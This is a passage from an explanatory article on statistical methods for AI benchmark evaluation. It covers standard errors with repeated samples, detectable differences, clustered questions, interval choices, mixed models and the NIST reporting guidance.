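Under the usual rule, a tester reports a difference when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the paired difference. If the true difference were exactly that large, noise would put the measured difference below this threshold half the time. For the measured difference to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. A test can therefore reliably detect only true differences of at least 2.8 standard errors.

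For two models with the variances above and 200 shared questions, that works out as follows.

| Samples per question from each model | Close versions (correlation 0.9) | Rival models (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 points | 11.0 points |
| 5 | 4.9 points | 8.5 points |
| 20 | 3.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Unlimited | 3.4 points | 7.7 points |

The table shows that this benchmark is unlikely to detect a two-point improvement from a new prompt, however many samples a developer takes. The developer can either find more questions or accept that the test may miss the improvement.

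Miller reverses the calculation to find how many questions a test needs. In one example, two models' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and there is no sampling noise. Miller concludes that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, so 727 questions are enough. In a second example, with 198 questions and sampling noise included, Miller finds that going from one sample to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8. Benchmarks with 50 or 100 questions are still far too small to detect a three-point difference between rival models.

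Preparing a test can also use up questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another, which prevents them from tuning the prompt to the questions that decide the score. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. On a small benchmark, this makes the score less precise. Keeping 50 of the 200 questions would double the standard error from 2.9 to 5.8 points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

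### Questions that share a source

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, and the number of groups can matter more than the number of questions. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, generated from a template. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu drew many simulated benchmarks of 100 problems from the results.

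The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points with one variant from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. An ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score in only 51% of the ten-template draws.

This is the same pooling error, with templates in place of questions and variants in place of samples. The intraclass correlation between variants was 0.74, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, and the standard deviation should grow by a factor of 2.8. It grew by a factor of 3.5 because the 100-template draws included a large share of the available templates and so varied unusually little. A formula that allowed for this predicted a factor of 3.49 on templates Qiu had held back, and the measured factor was 3.52.

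The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come from 12 software projects. Scores on 40 tasks chosen at random had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two projects. The 40 tasks from two projects therefore gave about as precise a score as 26 random ones.

Developers have published task-by-task results for many systems on this benchmark, and Qiu used the results from ten systems to predict the increase for 119 others. The prediction came within 3% of the median increase, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. A team planning a test on an established benchmark may therefore not need a pilot to estimate the increase, though the increase for any single system can be well above or below the median.

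### A worked report

Suppose a tester has now run the 200 questions with five samples each. The model gave 640 correct answers out of 1,000, and the questions divide up like this:

| Correct samples out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 42 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 24 | 92 |

These counts give a between-question variance of 0.15 and a within-question variance of 0.08. The standard error depends on what the tester wants to claim.

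| Claim | Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on similar new questions | √((0.15 + 0.08/5)/200) | 2.9 points | 58% to 70% |
| Score on these 200 questions | √(0.08/1,000) | 0.9 points | 62% to 66% |
| None (treats all 1,000 answers as independent) | √(0.64 × 0.36/1,000) | 1.5 points | 61% to 67% |

The last row shows the pooling error. Its interval is about half the correct width for new questions and 1.7 times the correct width for these questions.

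Calculating the first figure doesn't require splitting the variance. Miller recommends averaging the samples on each question and treating the 200 averages as the data. The averages have a standard deviation of 0.41, and dividing that by √200 gives 2.9 points.

Readers can also use the counts to see how the model is likely to behave. It solved 158 questions at least once, so pass@5 is 79%, and it solved 92 every time, so pass^5 is 46%. The outcome varied on 66 questions, a third of the benchmark.

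A short report could read: "The model scored 64% on 200 questions, with five samples per question. The standard error is 2.9 points if the score is used to estimate performance on similar questions, and 0.9 points for these questions alone. The model solved 46% of the questions in all five samples and 21% in none." The report would also include the settings and the scoring rule.

### Where the main proposals disagree

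Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the individual values. The method is simple and makes few assumptions about the model or the questions. Miller extends it to groups of related questions by adding a term for the correlation between scores within each group.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that many benchmarks are too small for the usual 95% confidence interval to be reliable. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and true scores from 0 to 100%. The interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

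The usual formula for the standard error fails most visibly when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 20 questions in a set, the formula gives a standard error of zero. If the model solves 19, the confidence interval runs from 85% to 105%, even though a score can't exceed 100%.

For one sample per question, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval (1927), which stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all scores as equally likely. For 20 successes out of 20, both run from about 84% to 100%. For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. The choice of interval makes little difference for scores in the middle of the range. For a score of 64% on 200 questions with one sample each, the usual interval is 57.3% to 70.7% and the Wilson interval is 57.1% to 70.3%.

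Neither formula allows for repeated samples, and putting all 1,000 answers into one of them would bring back the pooling error. Repeated samples call for a *hierarchical model*, in which each question has its own success probability. Those probabilities follow a distribution that the analyst estimates along with the mean score. Zhang and colleagues use such a model in *Beyond the Singular* and also map the questions by difficulty and meaning, which helps benchmark builders find faulty ones.

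Bowyer and colleagues built a hierarchical model for groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. It should work equally well for several samples of one question. In their simulations, it was the only method whose intervals were right at every dataset size. Miller's adjustment for groups gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. The comparison somewhat favours the hierarchical model, because the simulated data came from that same model. When they repeated the tests with true scores that didn't match the model's starting assumptions, it still generally did at least as well as the bell-curve methods.

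Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap, which Zhou and colleagues recommend, fails on small benchmarks. The practical difference is small at around 100 questions and moderate scores, since Zhou and colleagues' simulations on 99 problems gave about the right coverage. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't give a number of questions above which the bell curve is safe, because that depends on the case.

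NIST's AI 800-3, a report published in February 2026, names the two targets in the worked example. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the similar questions it could have included. Miller considers only generalized accuracy, while NIST lets evaluators choose either target but wants them to report which one they chose.

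NIST also proposes *generalized linear mixed models*, a type of hierarchical model. In a simple version, each language model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the log-odds of a correct answer equal the ability minus the difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 would have a 73% chance of solving a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 2. The analyst estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the results of many models.

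NIST tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. Its summary of the work, *New Report*, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, all three gave similar scores, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals and the simple average the widest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals that were much too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether one model beats another can depend on which accuracy the evaluator uses.

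The fitted difficulties also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. If a model is strong in physics and weak in chemistry, a single ability level describes it poorly, and the interval may be too narrow. NIST notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data, but this takes more statistical skill than averaging five marks and computing a standard deviation in a spreadsheet.

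For a benchmark with several hundred unrelated questions and a score well away from 0% and 100%, Miller's method is good enough. With a few dozen questions, or a score near either end, a Bayesian or Wilson interval is safer. A mixed model is worth the effort mainly for an organisation that tests many models on the same questions and also wants to learn about the questions.

### What official guidance asks for

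AI 800-2, a separate NIST document, covers how to run and report benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as a first public draft of voluntary guidance, with comments open until March 31. NIST doesn't appear to have finalised it. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates from the centre responsible included a newer draft on another subject but no final version of AI 800-2.

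Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft of NIST AI 800-2 calls for evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft doesn't require repeated trials. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it lists the number of trials per question among the settings and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions.

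The Princeton researchers, whose study of agents used five runs per task, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They argue that evaluators need repeated runs to measure consistency, regardless of how much the repeats improve the precision of the average. They also want evaluators to report the variance on each task, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, and say that nobody should present a single run as proof that a capability is reliable.

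The argument for repeating every question is sound for agents that act without supervision, where a company needs to know which tasks might fail. Doing this for every benchmark would be wasteful. Running a 12,000-question test five times instead of once means 48,000 extra answers, which would barely change the average. Repeating a few hundred randomly chosen questions would measure consistency well enough.

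In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States, published guidance that builds on the NIST draft and goes further on this point. The network tells evaluators to run several trials per question, balance the number against their budget, and record it. It also tells them to use power analysis where possible, name the method they used to combine the trials, and keep full logs. The guidance sets no minimum number of trials and does not rank these steps for evaluators with little money.

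### What a report needs, and what it can leave out

A reader can interpret a repeated-sample result properly if the report includes:

- the number of questions, the number of separate sources they come from, and the number of samples on each question
- the settings, meaning the model version, provider, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, tools, and limits on time and length
- the scoring rule, including who or what marked the answers, how refusals and timeouts counted, and how the tester combined the samples
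- the standard error for similar questions and the one for these questions, with the formula for each
- the distribution of success rates over questions, as in the small table of counts above
- the raw outcomes, with a mark for every sample and, where possible, the answer itself

For a comparison, Miller would add the paired difference between the models, its standard error, and the correlation between their marks.

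Most of this takes almost no extra work once the test is over. Every report, even one based on a single run, should include the counts, settings, scoring rule and marks. The marks matter most, because other people can use them to calculate nearly everything else. A developer who needs to keep the questions secret, or whose answers contain dangerous information, can withhold the text and still publish the marks.

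Only the standard error for these questions and the distribution of success rates require repeated samples, so a tester who has to limit the number of samples can drop these, starting with the distribution. The standard error needs only a rough estimate of the within-question variance, which takes far fewer samples. In the worked example, the tester could ask all 200 questions once and a random 100 of them a second time. About 16 of those 100 pairs would disagree, and half that share, 0.08, estimates the within-question variance, give or take 0.02. With 300 samples instead of 1,000, the standard errors would be about 3.2 points for similar questions and 1.7 for these.

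If even that is impractical, one sample per question still gives a valid standard error for the model's score on similar questions, 3.4 points in this case. The report should then say that the test did not measure consistency. A tester who wants to claim that a model is dependable, or that it never fails in some dangerous way, still needs repeated samples, because they are the evidence for the claim.
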